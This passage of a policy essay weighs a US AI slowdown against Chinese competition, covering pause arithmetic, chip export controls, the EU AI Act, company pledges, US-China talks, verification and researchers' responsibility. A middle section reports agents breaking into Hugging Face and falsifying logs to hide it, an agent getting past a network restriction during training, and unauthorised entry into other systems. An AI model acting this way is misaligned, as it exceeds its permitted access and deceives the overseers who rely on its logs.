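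Bloomberg then asked him to clarify. Guo said that AI's incredible speed made it more important to strengthen safeguards and "prevent it from getting out of control" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*). He mentioned a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which officials had released the day before. He also said that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

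Journalists generally took this as a refusal, as in Rao's (2026) *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. But neither the official transcript of 14 September nor Xinhua's account of the second answer contains an outright refusal. RBC-Ukraine's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, citing NBC News, gives a blunter version, in which the ministry calls the development of AI a trend that nobody can stop and urges countries to cooperate on its risks instead of holding it back. That report is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the ministry's own transcripts.

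Other evidence also suggests that China would carry on. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Later, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays both remarks from the South China Morning Post.

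But Gao did support restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These restrictions are close to the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists endorsed in Beijing in 2024. Gong wanted incident reporting to be mandatory and the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident. The panellists saw room for the United States and China to work together on safety, although they rejected a general slowdown.

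Even when both sides want safety, they may fear different things. Rao reports that China's minister of state security published an essay in September 2026 on six risks from AI, including the threat to the country's political regime. An American researcher who worries about losing control of a superintelligent system would probably not list that risk.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that China would carry on if the United States simply stopped. It doesn't show what China would do if the United States offered to accept the same limits as China, because the September appeal came with demands that China had strong reasons to reject.

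### Why American proposals look like a trap

In his essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. He also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). If both countries had slowed down on these terms, American companies would have kept their lead, and China would have found it harder to catch up afterwards. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and a Chinese reader could reasonably see it that way.

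In 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the limits on chip sales. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative involving limits on a capability "as being a trap". He also thinks they found the danger of losing control of AI rather abstract. These two explanations of the Chinese response are compatible, because someone who doesn't find a danger convincing will look for another reason why a rival keeps mentioning it.

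The timing of one call for restraint has added to the distrust. In June 2026 Anthropic called for leading laboratories to slow or pause their most advanced research. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

When American officials describe AI as a race, they also weaken Chinese advocates of safety. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan during a 2025 conference in Shanghai and declared a race for "global dominance" in the first line. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said at the time that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Chinese officials publicly reject the race framing. In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI should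 not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*). The statement proves little, because it doesn't commit China to anything.

Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in late August a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the two countries could have "substantive" talks only after the United States proved its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. This may be a way of putting off the talks, but it's also roughly what one would expect from a country that feared being the only one to hold back.

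American officials have a similar fear. Remler warned that talks could follow a familiar pattern, with China presenting itself as the weaker side and getting better terms. The Los Angeles Times mentions China's entry into the World Trade Organization as a case where American officials later felt they had given away too much.

### How far behind China is

Whether China would catch up during a pause depends first on the size of the gap. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. That percentage means little by itself because the scale has an arbitrary zero. With leading scores near 1,500, the gap is about 40 points. The scoring formula implies that people would choose the American model about 56% of the time.

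Developers in both countries have released new models since March, so this figure is already old. Later reports differ. KPBS wrote in September that Chinese models were, by some measures, as capable as American ones. Remler, however, said that many Chinese technologists had been impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had restricted because it could break into computer systems. Both reports could be accurate. Arena votes measure which answers people like, and two models could score nearly the same while one was much better at cyberattacks or research.

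For a pause, it is more useful to measure the gap between the two countries in time. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models overall by about four months. This is a rough proxy for that gap, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, though some open models are American too. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, which would make the national gap smaller than four months. American companies also have unreleased models that outsiders can't test, which would make it larger.

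### What a one-sided pause would cost

Suppose American developers are four months ahead of Chinese developers and stop making progress for *P* months. If the Chinese keep their usual pace, they gain one month on the Americans for every month of the pause. If they slow to half that pace, they gain half a month. The American lead at the end is therefore 4 − *sP* months, where *s* is the Chinese pace as a share of normal.

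| Chinese pace during the pause | American lead after 3 months | American lead after 12 months | China draws level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One and a half times normal | −0.5 months | −14 months | 2.7 months |
| Normal | 1 month | −8 months | 4 months |
| Half of normal | 2.5 months | −2 months | 8 months |
| A quarter of normal | 3.25 months | 1 month | 16 months |

A negative number means that China is ahead. The United States would keep its lead after a three-month pause unless China sped up considerably. It would lose the lead after a twelve-month pause unless China slowed to less than a third of its normal pace. With today's gap, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would put China two months ahead if it kept its normal pace, or leave it one month behind if it slowed to half that pace.

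These results depend heavily on the starting gap. If the real gap between the countries were eight months and China kept its normal pace during a year's pause, it would end up four months ahead instead of eight. If the gap were only one month, even a three-month pause would put China two months ahead.

American restraint could also slow Chinese developers if they depend on learning from American ones. One way to learn is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, KPBS reports. The agencies alleged that this was happening on an "industrial" scale, according to *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry called the claims groundless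 and said that many AI companies use distillation.

If Chinese companies advance by copying American models, as they are accused of doing, the case against a pause is weaker. An official who makes that accusation can't easily also argue that these companies would race ahead with no new American models to copy.

However, Chinese developers could still learn from the models American companies already sell, unless the companies withdrew them. They might keep their normal pace until they drew level after four months, and slow down only once they had no one to copy. At half pace from then on, they would be four months ahead at the end of a year, which is worse for the United States than the two months in the table. After a three-month pause, the American lead would be one month, the same as if China had not slowed at all. Learning from the leader is therefore a weaker reason to think a short pause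 would not set the United States back than to think a long one would set it back less than it first appears.

Nobody knows how fast China would advance during an American pause. A shortage of chips would still hold Chinese developers back, and Remler reports that some have said they may never catch up. But the Chinese government might treat the pause as an opportunity and spend more. If China did get ahead, American companies could regain the lead, since they could keep building data centres while they paused training and could learn from Chinese models in turn.

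All this assumes that every American developer stops together. If only one company paused, the first rival to benefit would probably be another American company. The Los Angeles Times lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as racing to AGI. The gaps between the leading American companies are probably shorter than the gap between the countries, so a company that stopped alone could lose its place within weeks. According to Kanchwala, Altman said that OpenAI's recent slowing of its internal development had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If that disadvantage is mainly against American rivals, part of what companies call the China problem is domestic, and American law could apply to all the companies involved.

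### Would a short lead last?

People who think a lead of a few months could matter in AI, though it sounds trivial for most technologies, usually expect automated AI research to make progress much faster. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate that, if nobody agrees to slow down, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade, which is ten times the usual pace. If the leader gets this speed-up four months before the follower, it makes as much progress in those four months as it would otherwise have made in 40. Once the follower speeds up too, it is still four months behind, but the difference in what the two countries' systems can do is ten times as large.

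By the same reasoning, a three-month pause that cut the American lead from four months to one would shrink that advantage from 40 months of ordinary progress to 10. The short leads in the table are therefore very valuable to anyone who expects such a speed-up soon.

But the reasoning doesn't show that a large technical advantage would become lasting power. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Countermeasures and espionage could also erode the advantage. History gives these doubts some support. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not gain permanent control over the Soviet Union. Superintelligent AI might be different, but no country has had it, so any claim about how long its owner would stay ahead is a guess.

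Some of Trump's officials don't see AI as a race to imminent AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, while he was the administration's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, according to Transformer. Competition for customers has no end point, so a three-month pause might lose American companies some sales, but they could win them back.

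People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly therefore have the most reason to fear losing a short lead. They also have the most reason to fear losing control of AI, because people would have little time to notice and correct a mistake.

### Whose lead would be worse?

The easiest argument for fearing a Chinese lead more is the risk of deliberate misuse. The Chinese government faces no competitive elections and few independent courts or newspapers that could stop it from using AI against its critics. This makes Amodei's fear of AI-enabled authoritarianism reasonable, even for someone who believes none of the slogans about a race.

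The comparison also depends on who would control an American lead, which at first would probably be companies. Amodei himself ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Chinese officials think American power is the greater danger. KPBS reports that the state security minister accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. His government has an interest in saying so, but people in countries that depend on American technology might agree with him.

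An accident in which people lost control of an AI would hurt both countries, so a Chinese lead would make that risk worse only if Chinese developers were less careful. It isn't clear from official statements whether they are. China's new safety framework recommends watching for progress that exceeds people's ability to keep control, according to Mint. This is only advice, and the delegation in Switzerland had shown little interest in the same problem two years earlier. In the United States, some company heads were asking in September 2026 for a slowdown, while President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as "a hoax".

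## What could do for AI what the NIH did for biology?

American developers would have less reason to fear that a rival would carry on while they held back if some body could restrain both at once. NIH's grant condition did this for competing biologists in the United States. The condition had five features: reach, penalty, monitoring, revision and assurance. Control over chips, laws governing a large market, agreement among companies and agreement between governments could each supply some of these for AI.

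### Control over chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and very few companies can make them. AI has no dominant funder, but Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia, an American company that designs chips for TSMC to make, accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

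A government that controlled the sale of these chips could use a licence much as NIH used a grant.

1. It lists the chips that need a licence, according to how fast they are.
2. A buyer applies, and states where the chips will go, who will use them and for what.
3. The licence sets conditions. One condition could be that nobody trains a model above a certain size on the chips without an outside safety review.
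4. Inspectors check that the chips stay where the buyer put them. A trusted computer can send a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up.
5. A buyer who breaks the conditions gets no more chips.

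Being cut off from new chips looks like a weaker penalty than losing NIH funding, because biologists had to renew their grants every year and a company keeps the chips it has already bought. But Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). If that growth continued, a company that could buy no more chips would after two years have about a tenth of its former share of the total. If everybody slowed down together, old chips would keep their value for longer and the threat would be somewhat weaker.

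Better training methods also weaken a limit on chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could get today's results with an eighth of the computation in two years. Stanford HAI reports that a recent model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), thanks to careful selection of its training data. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, which would eventually restrict universities and ordinary businesses.

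China is also trying to make its own chips. Huawei's share of world capacity is small but growing, according to Stanford HAI. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy with a licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks this is because China is building its own supply, and that he thinks it is "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying that American controls work. But if Chinese buyers are turning down better chips than China can make, someone there seems to value independence more than a few years of faster progress. Every new restriction strengthens the case for independence, so the United States may reduce its leverage by restricting chip sales.

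A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. American officials tried to stop this in November 2026.

### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the rule aims to stop people getting around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries.

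According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as based in its ultimate parent's country. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

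This is roughly one part in 23,000 of the world's AI computing capacity. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and in practice might manage 40% of that. At that speed, 750 of them would take about thirteen months to perform 10^25 operations, the point at which European law presumes a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risks. A training run ten times as large would take more than a decade.

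If a Chinese company rented 700 chips from each of twenty data centres for a single large training run, the data centres would have to be networked to share the work, and BIS adds up the capacity of data centres networked in this way. Splitting the rental would be more useful for running finished models or doing many small experiments.

BIS relies on the industry to do much of the monitoring, as NIH relied on university committees. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS treats the supplier as knowing about any forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips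 already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. Some other governments are collecting information too. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

BIS can also revise its rules quickly, perhaps too quickly for anyone to depend on them. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and controlled the export of some finished models. Four months later, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November rule formally abolished most of it.

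US export controls on chips are the closest thing in AI to the NIH grant condition in reach, penalty and monitoring, but their purpose is very different. NIH bound its own grantees for everyone's safety, whereas the United States is using chips to gain an advantage over another country. In five countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), BIS now requires a licence for any buyer because it fears smuggling, but exempts companies based in the United States if they report their purchases. An American company could train whatever it liked in Malaysia on the same chips that a Chinese company needed permission to rent. The controls therefore give Chinese developers no reason to expect American developers to slow down.

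Unlike a biologist with an NIH grant, China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, whose manufacturers need them, and the suspension was due to expire at the end of the month.

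The United States could still use chips to encourage collective restraint. Congress would probably have to pass a law applying the same conditions to training at home, since export controls cover sales abroad. American officials could then offer China more chips if it accepted those conditions. This offer would be much more like a grant than the present rule is, because the buyer would gain something by agreeing.

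### The law of a large market

The European Union's AI Act reaches foreign companies because they want European customers. Its rules for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The act's strictest duties apply to developers of models with systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must notify the Commission, test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

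This gives the Commission two of the NIH's advantages. It can revise the computation threshold without a new law, which will matter as training becomes more efficient. Its rules also treat American, Chinese and European companies alike, so nobody can easily dismiss them as one country's attempt to stay ahead of another.

The act is weaker on research because its duties depend on placing a model on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. If a company in California or Hangzhou trained a model and used it only there to speed up its own research, the Commission would have very little authority over it. Yet many of the people calling for restraint fear automated research most. The act does affect some research indirectly, since a developer that plans to sell in Europe has to document how it trained the model and consider the risks before release.

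Some companies keep products out of the European market. In 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not offer European customers a model that handled images and speech, because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Meta objected mainly to privacy law, but companies could also withhold products to avoid the AI Act's requirements.

### Agreement among companies

Until February 2026, Anthropic came close to promising to hold back even if its competitors didn't, by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

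The change made sense for a company that feared being overtaken, but a condition like this cannot produce collective restraint. If three companies are within a few weeks of one another and all follow it, none has a significant lead, so none pauses. If one company is four months ahead and considers a two-month lead significant, it can pause for two months before it has to start again. A promise to pause if the others paused would suit an assurance game much better, provided each company could check that the others had stopped.

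Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work later that year. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, an American government broadcaster. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own. OpenAI then suspended release training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

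On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October.

These pauses are evidence that a company can sometimes stop while its competitors carry on. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Sam Altman told the United Nations (UN) Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. But each company stopped to fix problems in its own systems and decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI began releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, less than a week after restarting its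 largest run. The companies have shown that they will stop work they cannot control, but it is harder to give up work that is going well.

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed something closer to an agreement, in three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk's support for the essay does not commit his company, xAI, to anything, and Mark Zuckerberg did not think the industry needed a general slowdown.

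Evaluators inside a laboratory could monitor what outsiders can't see. They might notice a dangerous training run before the company announced it, and could reassure a competitor that a promised pause was real. Coordinating the pace of progress is harder, because agreements between rivals to limit what they produce may violate American competition law. The companies might need the government's permission even if all of them wanted to slow down.

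On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its measures could make the companies more careful, but they don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

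All six signatories are American, and so are the two companies that promised to admit evaluators. No Chinese firm is party to the accord or the matching pledges. A Chinese firm, Zhipu AI, did join OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. That promise went further than the White House accord, although each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could punish a company that broke the promise.

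### Agreement between governments

Only the American and Chinese governments can bind nearly all the leading developers. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits between May and November 2026. The May talks in Beijing ended without a signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

More came out of the September summit in Washington, after which both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely, except that the American one calls the subject super intelligence. A few days before the summit, Bessent had met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI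 incidents that affected national security. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although Biden's officials had held talks with China in 2024.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents have already entered an American company's systems and an Australian government health portal without permission. If one of these agents shut down a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and employ technical staff to handle the warnings.

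They had published little of this when Trump reached Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. The two leaders were due to work out details on 19 November, but press accounts of their meeting mention no agreed threshold.

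That day Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He said he would not allow anything to "control and stifle" the technology, but that it had some bad elements to manage. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

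Trump then met Xi. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should start a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry described a shared duty to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

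It isn't clear whether the new understanding requires an officer to approve each strike or allows an officer to approve an entire operation and leave the individual strikes to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

None of these agreements limits research. An incident warning comes after something has gone wrong, and a rule about military decisions governs how an army uses existing AI. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Others VOA interviewed thought even a conversation about risks would be worthwhile. They may be right, since officials who have exchanged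 accurate warnings for a year would have more reason to believe each other about a pause.

Wider meetings look less promising. The G20, a group of large economies, is due to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). RIA Novosti's *США ожидают участие России и КНР на саммите G20, заявил Трамп* (2026) reports that Trump said on 4 December he expected China to be represented. But the United States set the agenda, and NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes it as favouring the use of AI to raise productivity over restrictive safety rules. China has started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of the organization's founding members, warned at the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology.

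### What verification would need

An agreement on restraint would need a way to catch a side that broke it. At the Security Council, Amodei suggested starting with a rule that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments.

A limit on training is easier to verify if inspectors can count what it limits, such as the number of operations in a training run. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how this could work. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model held in its memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced the recorded model. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

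Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips in a country had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Unregistered chips are a bigger problem, because no sample would include them. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, again assuming they ran at 40% of their peak speed. They would draw about 40 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A foreign government could probably find a building using that much power, but the building might look like any other data centre. If training became eight times as efficient, the same result would take about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts, which would be easier to hide.

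Most existing chips were not designed for such checks, but manufacturers could build the recording system into new ones. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made over the next two years would supply about nine-tenths of the total by the end of that period. TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, so few manufacturers would need persuading. China would have to accept the same system in Huawei's chips, and both sides would worry that inspectors might steal their companies' secrets.

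Some promises are much harder for inspectors to check. Automated research might consist of thousands of small experiments, each well below any limit on training. An army could show inspectors a weapon that requires human approval, then remove that requirement with a software update after they leave. Governments might have to enforce such promises through their own laws and rely on evaluators or whistleblowers to reveal breaches.

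The best chance of filling the NIH's role in AI may therefore be to combine two of the candidates. The United States and its partners could use the chip supply to enforce a limit on training, but China would have little reason to cooperate unless it had helped to set the limit and American companies obeyed it too. The table compares the candidates as of early December 2026.

| Feature | Chips | European market law | Company pledges | US–China talks |
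|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Most leading chips, but not Chinese ones | Models on the European market | A few American companies | Potentially nearly all leading developers |
| Feared penalty | Loss of future supply | Fines and loss of the European market | Damage to reputation | None |
| Monitoring | Sales records and checks on customers | Documents, evaluations and incident reports | Evaluators that two companies have promised | None yet |
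| Power to revise | Quick, but in one government's hands | The Commission can change thresholds | Each company can change its own policy | Both governments must agree |
| Assurance | Weak, because American companies face no matching limit | Good for products, weak for research | Weak, with no Chinese signatory | Weak, but regular contact could build it |

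## Does a foreign rival excuse researchers who carry on?

Nothing yet does for AI what NIH did for American biology, so for now much depends on what researchers choose to do. An AI researcher can justify carrying on with work she considers dangerous by saying that a foreign rival would do it anyway. Whether this is a good justification is an ethical question, but it helps to know first how people in the field think about their own responsibility.

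### Where AI researchers place responsibility

People interviewed about their responsibility have mostly accepted some of it and assigned the rest to others. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people who develop AI in Australia, seven each from universities, government and companies. All considered ethics an important part of their work. But they thought lawmakers, employers and clients set the terms they worked under, and that users and the machines shaped what happened after release. One said the "clients are in charge". Another compared AI developers to people who make guns for the army. The interviewees accepted responsibility for the technical work, since nobody else involved understood it.

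Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found something similar among 27 AI engineers in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The engineers saw that AI might do harm but nearly always thought preventing it was somebody else's job. One had built a translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, and he left any bias in the translations to the client who would use it. He seemed to Widder and Nafus to be stating what he believed were facts rather than making excuses. A researcher who worked for the military worried more about statistical bias inside a weapon than about whom his customers would aim it at.

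More recent studies have found much the same. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) interviewed developers, among others. One interviewee described AI as "bits on bits on bits on bits", which made it hard for him to say who was responsible for its effects. One developer, however, insisted that his colleagues could not blame the data. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) examined how computer science students in Canada and the United States justified their choice of employer. The most common kind of answer, from 18% of respondents, was what psychologists call moral disengagement, which includes playing down a harm or shifting responsibility for it. A few students held managers responsible or hoped for legislation.

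Surveys cover more people but include fewer questions about responsibility. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks. Being concerned about a risk does not mean accepting a duty to act on it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named a risk to humanity's existence.

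An earlier report on the same survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), notes that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely, and describes a sense of technological inevitability in AI research. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. People who think a technology is inevitable may find it easier to believe that their own part in it makes no difference. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists the habit of presenting AI as inevitable or beyond human control among the conditions under which nobody can be held to account for it. Still, a researcher who expects AGI to arrive whatever she does could accept responsibility for how it arrives.

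Very little of this evidence concerns national rivalry. Orr and Davis do not list foreign competitors among the people and things their interviewees held responsible. None of the fifteen most common worries in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was about a contest between nations. The survey was in English, and only about 300 of the respondents who gave their country worked in China, so we could have learned little from it about Chinese researchers' views of the rivalry anyway.

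*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to the subject. It reports interviews with 25 researchers, eleven of them current or former staff of leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The competition they described was mainly between companies. A startup founder said that the laboratories "need to and want to win against each other". China came up only briefly, when a professor from there said that Chinese companies just wanted to use AI to make money.

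The claim that a foreign rival reduces a researcher's responsibility therefore comes mostly from executives and officials, and nobody seems to have measured how many researchers believe it. The interviews suggest that researchers might adopt it easily, because many already assign responsibility to a client, a user or a lawmaker and could also assign it to a foreign laboratory.

### Three arguments for carrying on

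Someone who sees AI as a race might say that China won't stop, that nobody could organise a pause anyway, and that Washington should deal with it. These are separate arguments, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. They also differ in whether they would justify carrying on or only excuse it. Justifying an act means claiming it was right, while excusing it means admitting it was wrong but claiming that the person deserves less blame, or none.

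Imagine a researcher called Hannah at a leading AI company in California. Her team builds software that designs and runs AI experiments. A person has to approve every change the software makes to its own code, which delays the company's research by about a week a year. Hannah's manager asks her to remove the approval step, saying that Chinese laboratories won't wait. She thinks removing it would be dangerous, but she can see three ways to defend doing so.

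She could argue that a worse actor would do it instead:

1. If we hold back, a Chinese laboratory will do this work.
2. The world will be worse off if that laboratory gets there first.
3. By carrying on, I make that less likely.
4. When somebody will do the work anyway, it is right to do whatever leads to the less bad result.
5. So I am right to carry on.

This is a justification. If it succeeds, Hannah has nothing to apologise for.

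She could argue that the field cannot coordinate:

1. Holding back would reduce the danger only if most of the leading researchers did it together.
2. They have no way to make such a decision together or to enforce it.
3. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
4. So AI researchers have no duty to hold back together, and I am not to blame for carrying on.

This works as an excuse. Hannah admits that collective restraint would be better but says she can't be blamed for its absence.

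Or she could argue that restraint is a matter for governments:

1. The speed of AI development affects everybody, so only a government has the authority to limit it.
2. My government allows this work.
3. People who leave a decision to those entitled to make it, and obey the rules, do nothing wrong.
4. So I may carry on.

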